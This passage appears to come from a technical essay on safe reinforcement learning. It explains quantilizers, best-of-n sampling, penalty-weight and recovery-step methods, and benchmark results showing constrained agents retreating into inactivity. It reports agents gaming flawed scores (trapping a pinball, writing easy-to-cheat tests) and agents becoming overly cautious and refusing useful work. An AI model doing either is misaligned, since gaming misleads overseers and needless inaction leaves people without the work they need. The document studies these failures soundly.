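- **Video Pinball.** The player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely, but the score counted points earned that way. Carey used 380 recorded games.

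Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by score, keeping the top fraction q, and training a neural network to imitate that fraction. The method description gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results also include 0.1 and 0.01.

In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better at what the designer wanted than agents trained to maximize the score. Among the maximizers, for instance, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger values of q did not. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

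These results didn't match the theory, since quantilizing worked best in Hopper but only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer and learn from a limited sample of behaviour. Lack of data may explain part of the shortfall, because the top 1% of demonstrations amounts to about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. With only five training runs per method, the experiments are stronger evidence against maximizing a flawed score than for choosing quantilizing over imitation.

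### Relatives in language models

Language models make a quantilizer much easier to build because they already provide a probability distribution to sample from. A developer could generate many responses, score them with a reward model (a second model trained to predict human ratings) and pick one at random from the top fraction. Developers more often use best-of-n sampling, a simpler method that generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

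Best-of-n has its own version of the quantilizer's guarantee. A response can win only if it is among the n that the model generated, so its probability rises at most n-fold, and so does any hidden cost. Best-of-10 therefore has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If no scores tie, the winner of ten ranks at the 91st percentile on average, while the quantilizer's choice ranks at the 95th, as one would expect from Taylor's theorem. In return, best-of-10 stays closer to the original distribution. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier each chosen response has become. For best-of-n it equals

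ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.40 for n = 10, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer.

If the delivery robot drew ten plans from its operators' distribution and kept the one with the best delivery score, it would take the slow route on 99.8% of shifts and lock the doors on 0.1%. On the remaining 0.1%, it would draw neither plan and score zero. With 1,000 draws, it would lock the doors on about 10% of shifts, and with 10,000 on about 63%. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes the same danger in language models. Best-of-n works remarkably well even when n is small, but if the reward model is imperfect, raising n can select responses that score well but are worse.

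The other common method is to train the model to maximize its expected reward minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

b(a) × exp(U(a)/β).

The delivery robot locks the doors on about 0.05% of shifts with β = 1, 3% with β = 0.2 and 81% with β = 0.1. A divergence penalty doesn't set a fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become, because the result depends on the size of the score. If an error gave locking a score of 20 deliveries instead of nine, the robot with β = 1 would lock the doors on about 97% of shifts. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still lock them on 0.1%, because it uses only the ranking. This is an advantage when the largest errors are in the highest scores.

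Carey warns of a related problem with methods that add an imitation reward to the task reward and then choose the single best action. The hidden losses could be unlimited, because the chosen action may be one that people almost never take. A model trained with a divergence penalty still chooses among many responses, so it avoids the extreme form of this problem.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the two methods. Its procedure picks one of n samples at random, favoring higher rewards to a degree set by a temperature, rather than always taking the highest. As n grows, the result approaches the optimal distribution under a divergence penalty, and the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The n-fold ceiling also applies, because the output is still one of n samples.

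*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) extends this view to how a model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. Always taking the highest-scoring token and sampling with some randomness are both solutions to one problem, which balances the expected score against a regularization term. Here, though, the scores come from the model itself, so the randomness spreads out its choices without tying them to a separate source that someone has reason to trust.

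That trust is also the weak point of using a language model as an agent's base distribution. Language models learn from fiction as well as from records of real conduct, so an action that is common in their output may not be common among sensible people. The n-fold ceiling still holds, but it is n times whatever harm the original model would do.

### The cost in performance

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss satisficers and quantilizers as ways to make an agent optimize less strongly. They expect a significant loss of performance because these designs restrict all of the agent's planning and execution, and they don't expect the benefits to justify that loss.

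Shah and colleagues give no measurements to support this forecast. They acknowledge that most methods of limiting optimization have not been tested in frontier AI systems, and they call for more experiments. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The loss is larger when ordinary conduct succeeds less often. The delivery robot gives up one delivery in nine, which most offices would accept to keep the corridor open. A system meant to find a cure that no human researcher has found would give up nearly everything. The forecast therefore looks right for the most ambitious uses of AI and too pessimistic for routine ones.

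Shah and colleagues also describe the intuition behind these designs, which is that an agent has to optimize harder to find a way of cheating than to find the intended behaviour. The maze robots described earlier are a counterexample, but quantilizers rely instead on harmful plans being rare in the base distribution. A designer can check this for known harms by looking at records of what people did.

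Shah and colleagues report tests in language-model agents for only one method in this group, which limits how far ahead the agent optimizes. During training, a trusted overseer rates whether each step looks sensible, and the agent gets no reward for the step's later consequences. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. Ordinary training would reward it for writing tests that were easy to cheat, but this method avoided that because the overseer had no reason to rate such tests highly. However, a simple version of the method might produce agents that can't make long-term plans.

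## How training under a constraint gets stuck

The satisficers and quantilizers described so far choose among plans with known results. Most agents instead learn a policy by trial and error, and they can end up inactive even when a safe and useful policy exists. Training moves the policy in small steps, each based on recent experience, and those steps may never reach the useful policy.

### Penalty weights that only rise

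A common training method turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts the penalty weight along the way. The agent learns to maximize J_r − λJ_c, and after each batch of runs the training program sets

new λ = max(0, λ + k(J_c − d))

where k is a step size. Cost above the limit raises the weight, and cost below the limit lowers it.

Suppose the delivery robot cannot control the doors and learns this way with k = 10,000 and a limit of 0.002. The weight starts at zero, so the robot takes the direct route, and that route's risk of 0.01 raises the weight by 80 per update. The slow route becomes the better choice when the weight passes 222, and after three updates the weight is 240. The slow route's risk is below the limit, so the weight then falls by 10 per update until it drops below 222 and the robot returns to the direct route. The robot settles into a cycle of one update on the direct route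 and eight on the slow one, with an average risk of exactly 0.002.

When the limit d is zero, J_c − d is never negative, so the weight can never fall. The weight reaches 300 after three updates on the direct route, then rises by 10 with each update on the slow route. After about 860 slow-route updates it passes 8,889, and the robot stays on its charger permanently.

No plan in that example has zero risk, but the same thing can happen when one does. Suppose the charger is perfectly safe, and practice would eventually make the slow route perfectly safe too. Collisions on early trips push the weight up to 10,000. At that weight, a trip with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision loses ten deliveries in penalties on average and earns only eight, so the robot stays parked. A parked robot has no collisions, so the weight stays at 10,000 and the robot never gets the practice that would make the route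 safe. Wagner and colleagues observe that results under a zero limit therefore depend heavily on the starting weight, which can permit unsafe behaviour if it is small and cause lasting caution if it is large.

When the limit is positive, the weight can come down. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used positive limits, and the average weight in its simulated navigation and running tasks peaked within the first three episodes and then slowly declined. The paper also tested fixed weights. The largest that kept average reward above 75% of its unpenalized level was 1 in one task and 30 in two others, so a weight that is tolerable in one task can be far too high in another.

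Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found an even narrower margin. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, it collected plenty of reward but violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5 it kept violations to a minimum but never learned to earn any reward. They also tried an adjustable weight that started at 1,000. In their simplest tasks, this kept agents within the safety limit but could substantially reduce reward. A high starting weight also doesn't guarantee safety later, because an agent may learn a new and riskier skill after the weight has come down.

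Large weights also make training unstable, so *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) divides the whole objective by 1 + λ:

(J_r − λJ_c) / (1 + λ)

As λ rises, reward makes up less of the total weight, falling from a tenth at λ = 9 to a thousandth at λ = 999. In the limit, the agent only minimizes cost, which is the instruction that kept the delivery robot on its charger.

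Adjusting the weight more precisely doesn't help by itself. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed policy, the exact solution for the weight is zero if cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if cost is above it. Gradual updates avoid that jump, but the weight and the policy can then oscillate as each reacts to the other, as they did for the delivery robot. Yu and colleagues instead recompute a smoothly varying weight from recent runs. Since this weight doesn't accumulate, it could in principle fall even under a zero limit once violations became rare. They didn't test a zero limit, however. Their tests on HASARD, a set of tasks in which agents see through a camera, used limits of 5 and 50.

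A penalty can also cause excessive caution in an agent that is already within its limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) give agents a bonus for staying below the limit, so that they don't stay right at its edge. They warn that if the bonus keeps growing as the agent moves further below the limit, it can outweigh the task, and the agent may never reach its goal. Their bonus therefore levels off. In its simplest form, it is 0.63 for a margin of one unit below the limit, 0.99 for a margin of five, and never more than 1.

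### Recovery steps that ignore reward

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training, including the early ones. Each update has four stages:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how small changes to it would affect reward and cost.
2. Consider only policies in a trust region, meaning those whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. The estimates are unreliable further away.
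3. If any policy in the region should meet the limit, move to the one with the highest predicted reward.
4. If none should, take a recovery step, which cuts cost as much as the region allows.

The recovery step changes the policy's parameters θ to

θ − √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

where b is the gradient of cost and H measures how strongly behaviour responds to each parameter. The gradient of reward appears nowhere in the formula.

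Achiam and colleagues meant recovery for the occasional bad update, and in their simplest tasks CPO held cost almost exactly at the limit. But when the limit is zero, any mistake puts the learner over it, so recovery can take up most of training.

Wagner and colleagues show the damage with their two-state problem, in which an agent may enter a risky state and then act safely or dangerously. Let p be the probability that it enters the risky state and x the probability that it then acts dangerously. Cost is proportional to p × x, and the best policy has p = 1 and x = 0.

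A recovery step can lower cost by reducing x, which corrects the mistake, or by reducing p, which avoids the place where the agent makes it. It never raises p, because making the same change to x and leaving p alone would give a lower cost and use less of the trust region. Recovery also never ends in this problem. Reducing any action's probability to zero would make the KL divergence infinite, so x, and therefore cost, always stays slightly above zero.

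If the steps are very small and there is almost no discounting, the quantity

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

stays constant throughout recovery. This makes it possible to work out where an agent that starts with p = 0.5 will end up:

| Starting chance of acting dangerously inside | Final chance of acting dangerously inside | Final chance of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 47% |
| 50% | almost 0% | 33% |
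| 90% | almost 0% | 9% |

In every row, the agent learns to act safely in the risky state, so by the end of training it could enter that state every time with almost no harm. But it has also learned to stay away, and the worse it behaved there at first, the more it stays away.

A real learner measures cost from a finite batch of runs, so a batch that happens to contain no violations can end recovery. Such batches are rare on harder tasks. The retreating robot described earlier was trained with CPO, and 86% of its runs were free of violations. At that rate, only about 5% of 20-run batches would have no violations.

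Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the direction that would increase reward fastest. An update at 90° doesn't increase reward, and one at a larger angle reduces it. In a task where a simulated car drives in circles, most of CPO's updates were at around 90° or more, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery.

Later methods handle recovery differently. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reduces cost while preserving reward where it can, and otherwise searches for the safe policy that loses the least reward. That would discourage much of the retreat in the two-state problem, since entering less often loses reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead adds a second kind of recovery step. It first reduces average cost, then a bound on bad outcomes, and pursues reward only when it can satisfy both within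 the trust region. Wagner and colleagues' own method has no separate recovery phase.

### Worst-case cost critics

An agent can also get stuck because it misjudges an action's cost. Many learners use critics, which are learned functions that predict future reward or cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that safe reinforcement learning usually has one critic for reward and one for cost, and that training makes an action less likely if its predicted cost is above average for the state. If the cost critic overestimates the cost of a useful action, the agent learns to avoid it.

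An ordinary cost critic predicts the average. A worst-case cost critic learns the whole distribution of costs and averages its worst part, which is the CVaR described earlier:

Q_worst(s, a) = (1/α) ∫ Z_u(s, a) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here Z_u is the cost that a fraction u of runs do not exceed. With α = 0.05, the estimate depends on the worst 5% of runs, so a few unlucky runs can raise it a lot.

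*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) tested such a critic in a small maze called GuardedMaze. The agent loses one point per step for up to 32 steps and gains 16 for reaching the goal. A short path past a guard post has a cost of 2 if the guard is away or 20 if the guard is there. A longer path always has a cost of 4. The agent can't see whether the guard is there, and its average cost in the worst 5% of runs must not exceed 5.

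| Choice | Average cost, guard present 15% of the time | Average cost, guard present 10% of the time | Average cost in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long path. Taking neither path is also safe, but the agent then loses the full 32 points and earns nothing for the goal.

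McCarthy and colleagues trained each of three agents ten times in each setting. One looked only at average cost. Another, called WCSAC, used a worst-case critic. The third was their own method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), which adds a different way of exploring. These are the shares of training runs that ended with the agent taking the long path:

| Agent | Guard present 15% of the time | Guard present 10% of the time |
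|---|---|---|
| Average cost only | 0% | 0% |
| WCSAC | 60% | 30% |
| ORAC | 100% | 80% |

The agent that looked only at average cost always took the short path. WCSAC could get stuck taking neither path, even though McCarthy and colleagues had added a small bonus in one corner to encourage agents to explore the long path. They attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long path and therefore exploring too little. That is plausible, but counts of which path an agent took don't show what its critic predicted.

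### How optimistic exploration works

ORAC keeps the same cautious objective for the policy it is learning but gathers its data with a more hopeful one. It trains several critics from different random starting points and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. When exploring, it uses

optimistic reward = average estimate + β_r × spread

optimistic cost = average estimate − β_c × spread

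where the spread is the standard deviation across critics. It then shifts its actions toward high optimistic reward and low optimistic cost, within a limit on how far they may move from the learned policy. It also reduces the penalty weight by the amount that the optimistic cost falls short of the limit, though never below zero.

Suppose two critics put the worst-case cost of the long path at 4 and 10. The average is 7, so a cautious agent with a limit of 5 stays away. The spread is 3, so with β_c = 2, the value used in the maze, the optimistic cost is 1. A penalty weight of 2 then drops to zero while the agent explores that path. The agent tries the path and finds that the cost is 4, which corrects the critics' estimates.

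The method depends on the two critics disagreeing. If both had estimated the cost at 7, the optimistic cost would also be 7, and the agent would have no extra incentive to explore. Critics that learn from the same data can easily make the same mistake, and McCarthy and colleagues list better uncertainty estimates as future work.

Across both settings, ORAC found the long path in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that ORAC also learns faster is weaker. With the guard present 15% of the time, ORAC took 230,000 steps on average and WCSAC took 308,000, but these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's successful runs averaged about 180,000. In the other setting, ORAC was faster even among successful runs, averaging about 204,000 steps to WCSAC's 250,000.

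The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a robot drives to a goal, WCSAC with mild risk aversion earned 33.8 and ORAC 34.2, compared with 35.1 for the agent constrained only on average cost. Risk aversion had hardly reduced reward there, so ORAC had little to recover. In CityLearn, a simulation of a building that has to stay comfortable through power cuts, WCSAC scored −1,418, ORAC −1,299 and the average-cost agent −606. ORAC closed about 15% of the gap between the other two. Some of the remaining gap exists because WCSAC and ORAC stayed within the cost limit and the average-cost agent did not.

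### Learning only from the worst runs

A risk-averse agent can fail in the same kind of maze without overestimating any cost. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the original version, in which the guard takes points from the agent's score. The paper studies a standard method that runs a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst fraction α and adjusts the policy to improve those. The method weights each of these episodes by how far its score falls below the best score in the group.

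Early in training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard, so they all had the same low score. Suppose 90 episodes in a batch of 100 score −32. With α = 0.05, the method learns only from the worst five, which all score −32, so the differences between them are zero and the policy doesn't change. The method discards the other 95, including any in which the agent happened to take the long path and succeed, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success.

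They prove that if a fraction β of episodes share the worst score, and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With 400 episodes, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

To fix this, they start with α = 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and gradually reduce it. They also sample difficult conditions more often, so that the agent still meets the guard. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) found the same failure in a modified version of the maze and avoided it by mixing in a policy that maximizes average score. That policy reached the goal often enough early on to give the risk-averse learner successful episodes to learn from.

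### Avoidance that confirms itself

An agent's overestimates of risk last longer than its underestimates because it learns about an action mainly by taking it. If it underestimates a risk, it takes the action, something goes wrong, and it raises its estimate. If it overestimates the risk, it avoids the action and gets no evidence that it was wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates the slow route's risk as collisions divided by trips, and each collision carries a penalty of 1,000 deliveries. The route is worth taking if its risk is below 0.0081. The true risk is 0.001, so the robot should keep using it. But a single collision in the first 123 trips pushes the estimate above that threshold, and about 12% of robots will have one. Those robots return to their chargers and never make the next thousand trips, which would have shown that they were unlucky.

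The same process can leave an agent stuck in the two-state problem. If its chance of entering the risky state has fallen to 1 in 10,000 per run, about 90% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no entry, so they provide no data on how it would behave in that state.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that search only among policies they already believe to be safe. The best policy may lie outside that set, in which case the agent will never find it unless it deliberately enlarges the set. In the paper's method, the agent tries a new policy, tracks the accumulated cost, and switches to a trusted policy when necessary. This lets it visit places that the trusted policy would avoid.

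Exploring more has its own risks, and ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and colleagues, 2026) combines optimistic exploration with a control on how much unsafe behavior occurs while gathering data, and reports good results in navigation and driving simulations.

Some learners also have the opposite fault of underestimating cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trace many violations during training to critics with this fault. Their method stores unsafe states in a memory and adds cost to states in the same regions, with a correction to limit the resulting bias. Without that correction, one early accident could easily make the agent avoid a region permanently. A designer should therefore check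 whether a critic overestimates or underestimates cost before making it more or less pessimistic.

### When pessimism improves exploration

*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) found that giving more weight to bad runs can make an agent explore more. Training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely if they turn out worse. Bad runs contain more actions that turn out worse than expected, so emphasizing these runs mostly pushes the agent away from what it has been doing, which spreads out its choices. Emphasizing good runs instead makes the agent settle quickly on whatever has worked so far.

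They tested this in six of the most obstacle-filled Safety Gym tasks, with five training runs each and a fixed penalty for every violation. In five tasks, one pessimistic setting earned more total reward with fewer violations than two standard methods, and a less pessimistic one did so in the sixth. When the limit on violations was half of what an unconstrained agent would commit, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than every other method tested in all six tasks, with the same number of violations.

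These results are compatible with the failures in the maze because the pessimism was much milder. Under Markowitz and colleagues' main setting, a run at the 5th percentile counts about twice as much as normal and one at the 95th percentile about 0.4 times as much, so the agent still learns from its successes while giving more weight to its failures. The method that Greenberg and colleagues criticized, with α = 0.05, multiplies the weight of the worst 5% of runs by 20 and ignores the rest. The tasks also differ, since the Safety Gym robots earn reward for every bit of progress and the maze gives reward only at the end.

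More varied behaviour is only part of the explanation. Markowitz and colleagues note that one competing method explored more widely but did worse. They suggest that their agents also improved by repeatedly working on whatever the agents were doing worst at the time. The later maze experiments, from 2024 and 2025, used much stronger risk aversion, so they neither confirm nor contradict this result.

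### Telling the causes apart

Developers usually plot reward and cost over the course of training. All of these faults can produce the same curves, with low cost and reward near zero or below, so finding the cause requires other measurements.

| Likely cause | What to plot | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight too high | Penalty weight | Keeps rising or stays high while reward falls |
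| Constant recovery | Share of recovery steps, and angle between updates and the reward gradient | Mostly recovery, with angles around 90° or more |
| Overestimated cost | Predicted and measured cost of the same actions | Predictions stay well above measurements |
| Blindness to success | Size of the policy gradient, and spread of scores in the worst runs | Both near zero from early on |
| Self-confirming avoidance | Visits to the useful part of the task | Fall to almost none, after which the cost estimates there stop improving |

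To compare predicted with measured cost, a developer needs some runs in which the agent takes the action it has been avoiding. In a simulator, the developer can force it to. The 2024 maze paper plotted the size of the gradient to confirm that its risk-averse learner had stopped learning.

An agent can also look cautious only because of a fault in its training set-up. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that raising one learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 cut an agent's reward to about zero on a navigation task. In another case, a cost critic predicted about −800 when the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and reward collapsed as the agent pursued a cost reduction that did not exist. On a plot of reward alone, either agent could look overly cautious.

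If the plots are inconclusive, a developer can restart training from a policy that already does the task safely, perhaps one copied from human demonstrations, while keeping the current penalty weight and critics. If the agent keeps doing the task, it had failed to find the useful policy earlier, and better exploration or gentler recovery steps should help. If it returns to doing nothing, the weight or the cost estimates favor inactivity, and more exploration alone may not be enough.

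## Benchmark results and repairs

Small examples can show how training produces an inactive agent, but not how often. To find out, researchers run many learning algorithms on a benchmark, a shared set of simulated tasks with fixed rules for counting reward and cost.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

Most of the results below come from a benchmark that began as *Safety Gym*, which OpenAI released in 2019 to measure progress toward agents that respect safety constraints while they learn. It had three tasks and three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat floor; Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. After 2021, a software package that Safety Gym relied on stopped receiving updates, so Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium and added a library of 16 learning algorithms.

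Four kinds of task matter here:

| Task | What earns reward | What adds cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of goal positions | Entering hazard areas, touching vases |
| Push | Pushing a box to a series of goal positions | Entering hazard areas, hitting pillars |
| Circle | Driving fast around a circle | Crossing the boundary |
| Velocity | Running forward | Exceeding a speed limit |

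Goal, Push and Circle come in several levels of difficulty, and level 2 has the most hazards. In the version that Hazra and colleagues used, a Goal run lasts 1,000 steps. If every unsafe step counts as 1 toward the usual limit of 25, a robot can be unsafe for 2.5% of each run and still meet the limit.

### Two stricter measures

Average reward and average cost don't show whether the robot earned its reward in safe runs. Wagner and colleagues therefore add two measures. Over N runs, where run i has total reward R_i and total cost C_i,

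safety probability = (number of runs with C_i = 0) / N

safe reward = (sum of R_i over runs with C_i = 0) / N

Suppose a robot earns 4 points in each of ten runs but breaks a vase in three of them. Its average reward is 4, its safety probability is 0.7 and its safe reward is 2.8.

On a Goal task, a robot with a negative score would have scored higher by standing still. It would also have been safer, provided it didn't start in a hazard. An agent with a negative safe reward on a Goal task has therefore not traded reward for safety.

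### Ten algorithms under a zero limit

Wagner and colleagues compared their algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), with ten existing ones on seven tasks, at level 2 for tasks that have levels. They set the cost limit to zero for every existing algorithm. They trained each algorithm five times per task from different random starting points, for 20 million steps each time.

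The table gives the safe reward for SB-TRPO and four of the other methods, with the safety probability in brackets. CPO is the method whose recovery steps ignore reward, and C-TRPO is a variant that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. TRPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty weight during training, and P3O raises its penalty weight steadily to a fixed maximum.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
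|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (0.99) | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.54 (0.97) | 11 (0.81) | 7.1 (0.94) |
| Point Push | 0.33 (0.79) | −1.2 (0.77) | −1.4 (0.83) | −0.49 (0.78) | 0.23 (0.78) |
| Car Push | 0.38 (0.71) | −1.3 (0.93) | −1.2 (0.88) | −0.19 (0.89) | 0.29 (0.76) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (0.68) | −1.3 (0.86) | −2.2 (0.88) | 0.09 (0.79) | −0.02 (0.64) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (0.66) | −0.73 (0.82) | −1.9 (0.89) | 0.23 (0.75) | 0.36 (0.52) |
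| Hopper Velocity | 860 (1.0) | 880 (1.0) | 4.2 (1.0) | 72 (0.60) | 110 (0.98) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 (0.98) | −3.8 (0.99) | −18 (0.97) | 1.3 (0.33) | 94 (0.88) |

CPO and C-TRPO had negative safe rewards on five of the seven tasks. On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot should hop forward, C-TRPO never broke the speed limit, but its average return was 4.2, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO.

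Videos of the trained robots fit these numbers. On Car Circle, robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO moved back and forth near the centre of the circle instead of driving around it. On Car Goal, they kept away from the area with the goals and hazards, and on Swimmer Velocity, they sometimes swam backward or stayed in place.

Other algorithms were not cautious enough. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest safe reward, 2.2, but avoided violations in only 34% of its runs. PPO-Lagrangian earned 1.3 and was safe in 47%, and CUP earned 0.95 and was safe in 15%. None of the ten existing algorithms both earned a safe reward above 0.1 on this task and stayed safe in at least half of its runs.

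Some of the other methods did well on easier tasks. CPO matched SB-TRPO on Hopper Velocity and had no violations, so the recovery steps that seem to hurt it elsewhere did not hurt it there. On Swimmer Velocity, P3O earned almost twice SB-TRPO's safe reward, though with more unsafe runs. On Car Circle, FOCOPS earned a reward of 8.1 and was safe in 96% of runs, close to SB-TRPO on both measures.

No algorithm was close to perfectly safe on the Push and Goal tasks. The highest safety probabilities ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, and in every case the algorithm that achieved them had a negative safe reward. SB-TRPO violated the constraint in about a third of its Goal runs. Its average cost on Point Goal was 18, or about 56 per run with a violation. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to sparse feedback, because a robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets no warning.

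The comparison also favours SB-TRPO somewhat, because Wagner and colleagues chose its main setting after a small search, while the other algorithms kept their library defaults apart from the cost limit. The results are good evidence that standard algorithms often become overly cautious when someone sets their cost limit to zero without further tuning, but weaker evidence of how they would perform after careful tuning.

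### Demanding only part of the possible improvement

Where a CPO recovery step cuts cost as far as it can, SB-TRPO demands only a fraction β of that reduction, and Wagner and colleagues set β to 0.75. If the current policy has cost J_c and the lowest cost within reach is c*, the next policy must satisfy

new cost ≤ J_c − β(J_c − c*)

Among the policies that do, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward. For example, if the current cost is 10 and one update could bring it down to 6, the new policy may have a cost of up to 7. With β = 1, the cost would have to fall to 6, as CPO requires. In the two-state problem described earlier, the slack lets the agent correct its dangerous action without learning to avoid the risky state.

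A program can't search every policy in the trust region, so the working version combines two steps. One step raises reward as fast as the region allows, and the other lowers cost as fast as it allows. Let x be the predicted change in cost from the reward step and y the predicted change from the cost step, which is negative. The program averages the two, giving the cost step a weight of

μ = (x − βy) / (x − y)

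or zero if the reward step already cuts cost enough. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. Then μ = (2 + 3)/(2 + 4) = 5/6, and the combined step lowers cost by 3, exactly three quarters of what was possible. The other sixth of the update goes to reward.

Wagner and colleagues prove that an SB-TRPO update raises reward if the step is small enough, the estimates are exact, and the cost step doesn't itself work against reward. Without these conditions, SB-TRPO doesn't guarantee that reward rises. On Car Circle, most updates were within 60° to 70° of the direction that raises reward fastest, so they usually improved reward.

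Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made the agents safer but reduced their reward, in a nearly linear trade-off. The right value depends on other design choices, such as how long-term reward and cost are estimated. The main experiments estimated them directly from complete runs. When Wagner and colleagues used learned critics instead and kept β at 0.75, safe reward on Car Goal rose from 1.4 to 5.9, but the share of safe runs fell from 66% to 40%. On Swimmer Velocity, the same change made every run safe but cut safe reward from 48 to 0.67, so even this repair can produce an agent that hardly does its task.

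### Raising the limit to 15

The retreat might come from the algorithms or from the zero limit. Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the existing algorithms with a limit of 15 on four tasks. These are the results for the two that retreated most:

| Task | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 | C-TRPO, limit 0 | C-TRPO, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 (0.99) | 8.3 (0.54) | 0.54 (0.97) | 11 (0.69) |
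| Point Push | −1.2 (0.77) | 0.24 (0.61) | −1.4 (0.83) | 0.48 (0.58) |
| Point Goal | −1.3 (0.86) | 0.29 (0.69) | −2.2 (0.88) | 1.2 (0.66) |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8 (0.99) | 0.001 (0.001) | −18 (0.97) | 0.05 (0.009) |

With the higher limit, both algorithms stopped retreating on the first three tasks, but more of their runs contained violations. On Swimmer Velocity, nearly every run contained one. A limit on average cost allows a little speeding in every run, and almost every run then gets a safe reward of zero, however far the robot swam.

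Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the higher limit made agents much less safe without substantially improving reward. On Car Circle, however, CPO's safe reward rose almost ninefold and C-TRPO's about twentyfold, so the conclusion holds only for the other two algorithms. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO, which scored 1.6 and was safe in 68% of runs.

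Much of the retreat therefore came from giving a zero limit to algorithms designed for positive ones. Where some violations are tolerable, a small positive limit is a simple repair. The designer still has to find the right limit for each task, since a limit of 15 helped on Point Goal but made nearly every Swimmer run unsafe. This repair isn't available where no violation is tolerable, as in the dispute over zero limits.

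### Matching the correction to the constraint

Even under a positive limit, an adjustable penalty weight can oscillate because it reacts late to violations. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a second, temporary penalty. Their Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization uses

total weight = λ + α × (cost above the limit) / (steepness²)

where steepness measures how strongly cost responds to a small change in the policy, and α sets how fast to correct. The added part is zero whenever the agent is within its limit.

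Suppose cost is 10 above the limit and α = 0.3. The added weight is 0.75 if the steepness is 2, and 0.03 if it is 10. In both cases, a full step is meant to remove 3 units of cost, or 30% of the excess. A method that ignored steepness would correct too weakly in the first case or overcorrect in the second, making the agent needlessly cautious.

Belouadah and colleagues tested this on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO earned more reward than any other agent that met the limit, though sometimes only slightly more. On Point Goal, it earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while APPO, an earlier penalty method, earned 23.1 at a cost of 24.3. In three running tasks, CSPO also lost little reward while returning to safety, scoring between 0.99 and 1.04 on a measure of how much reward it kept.

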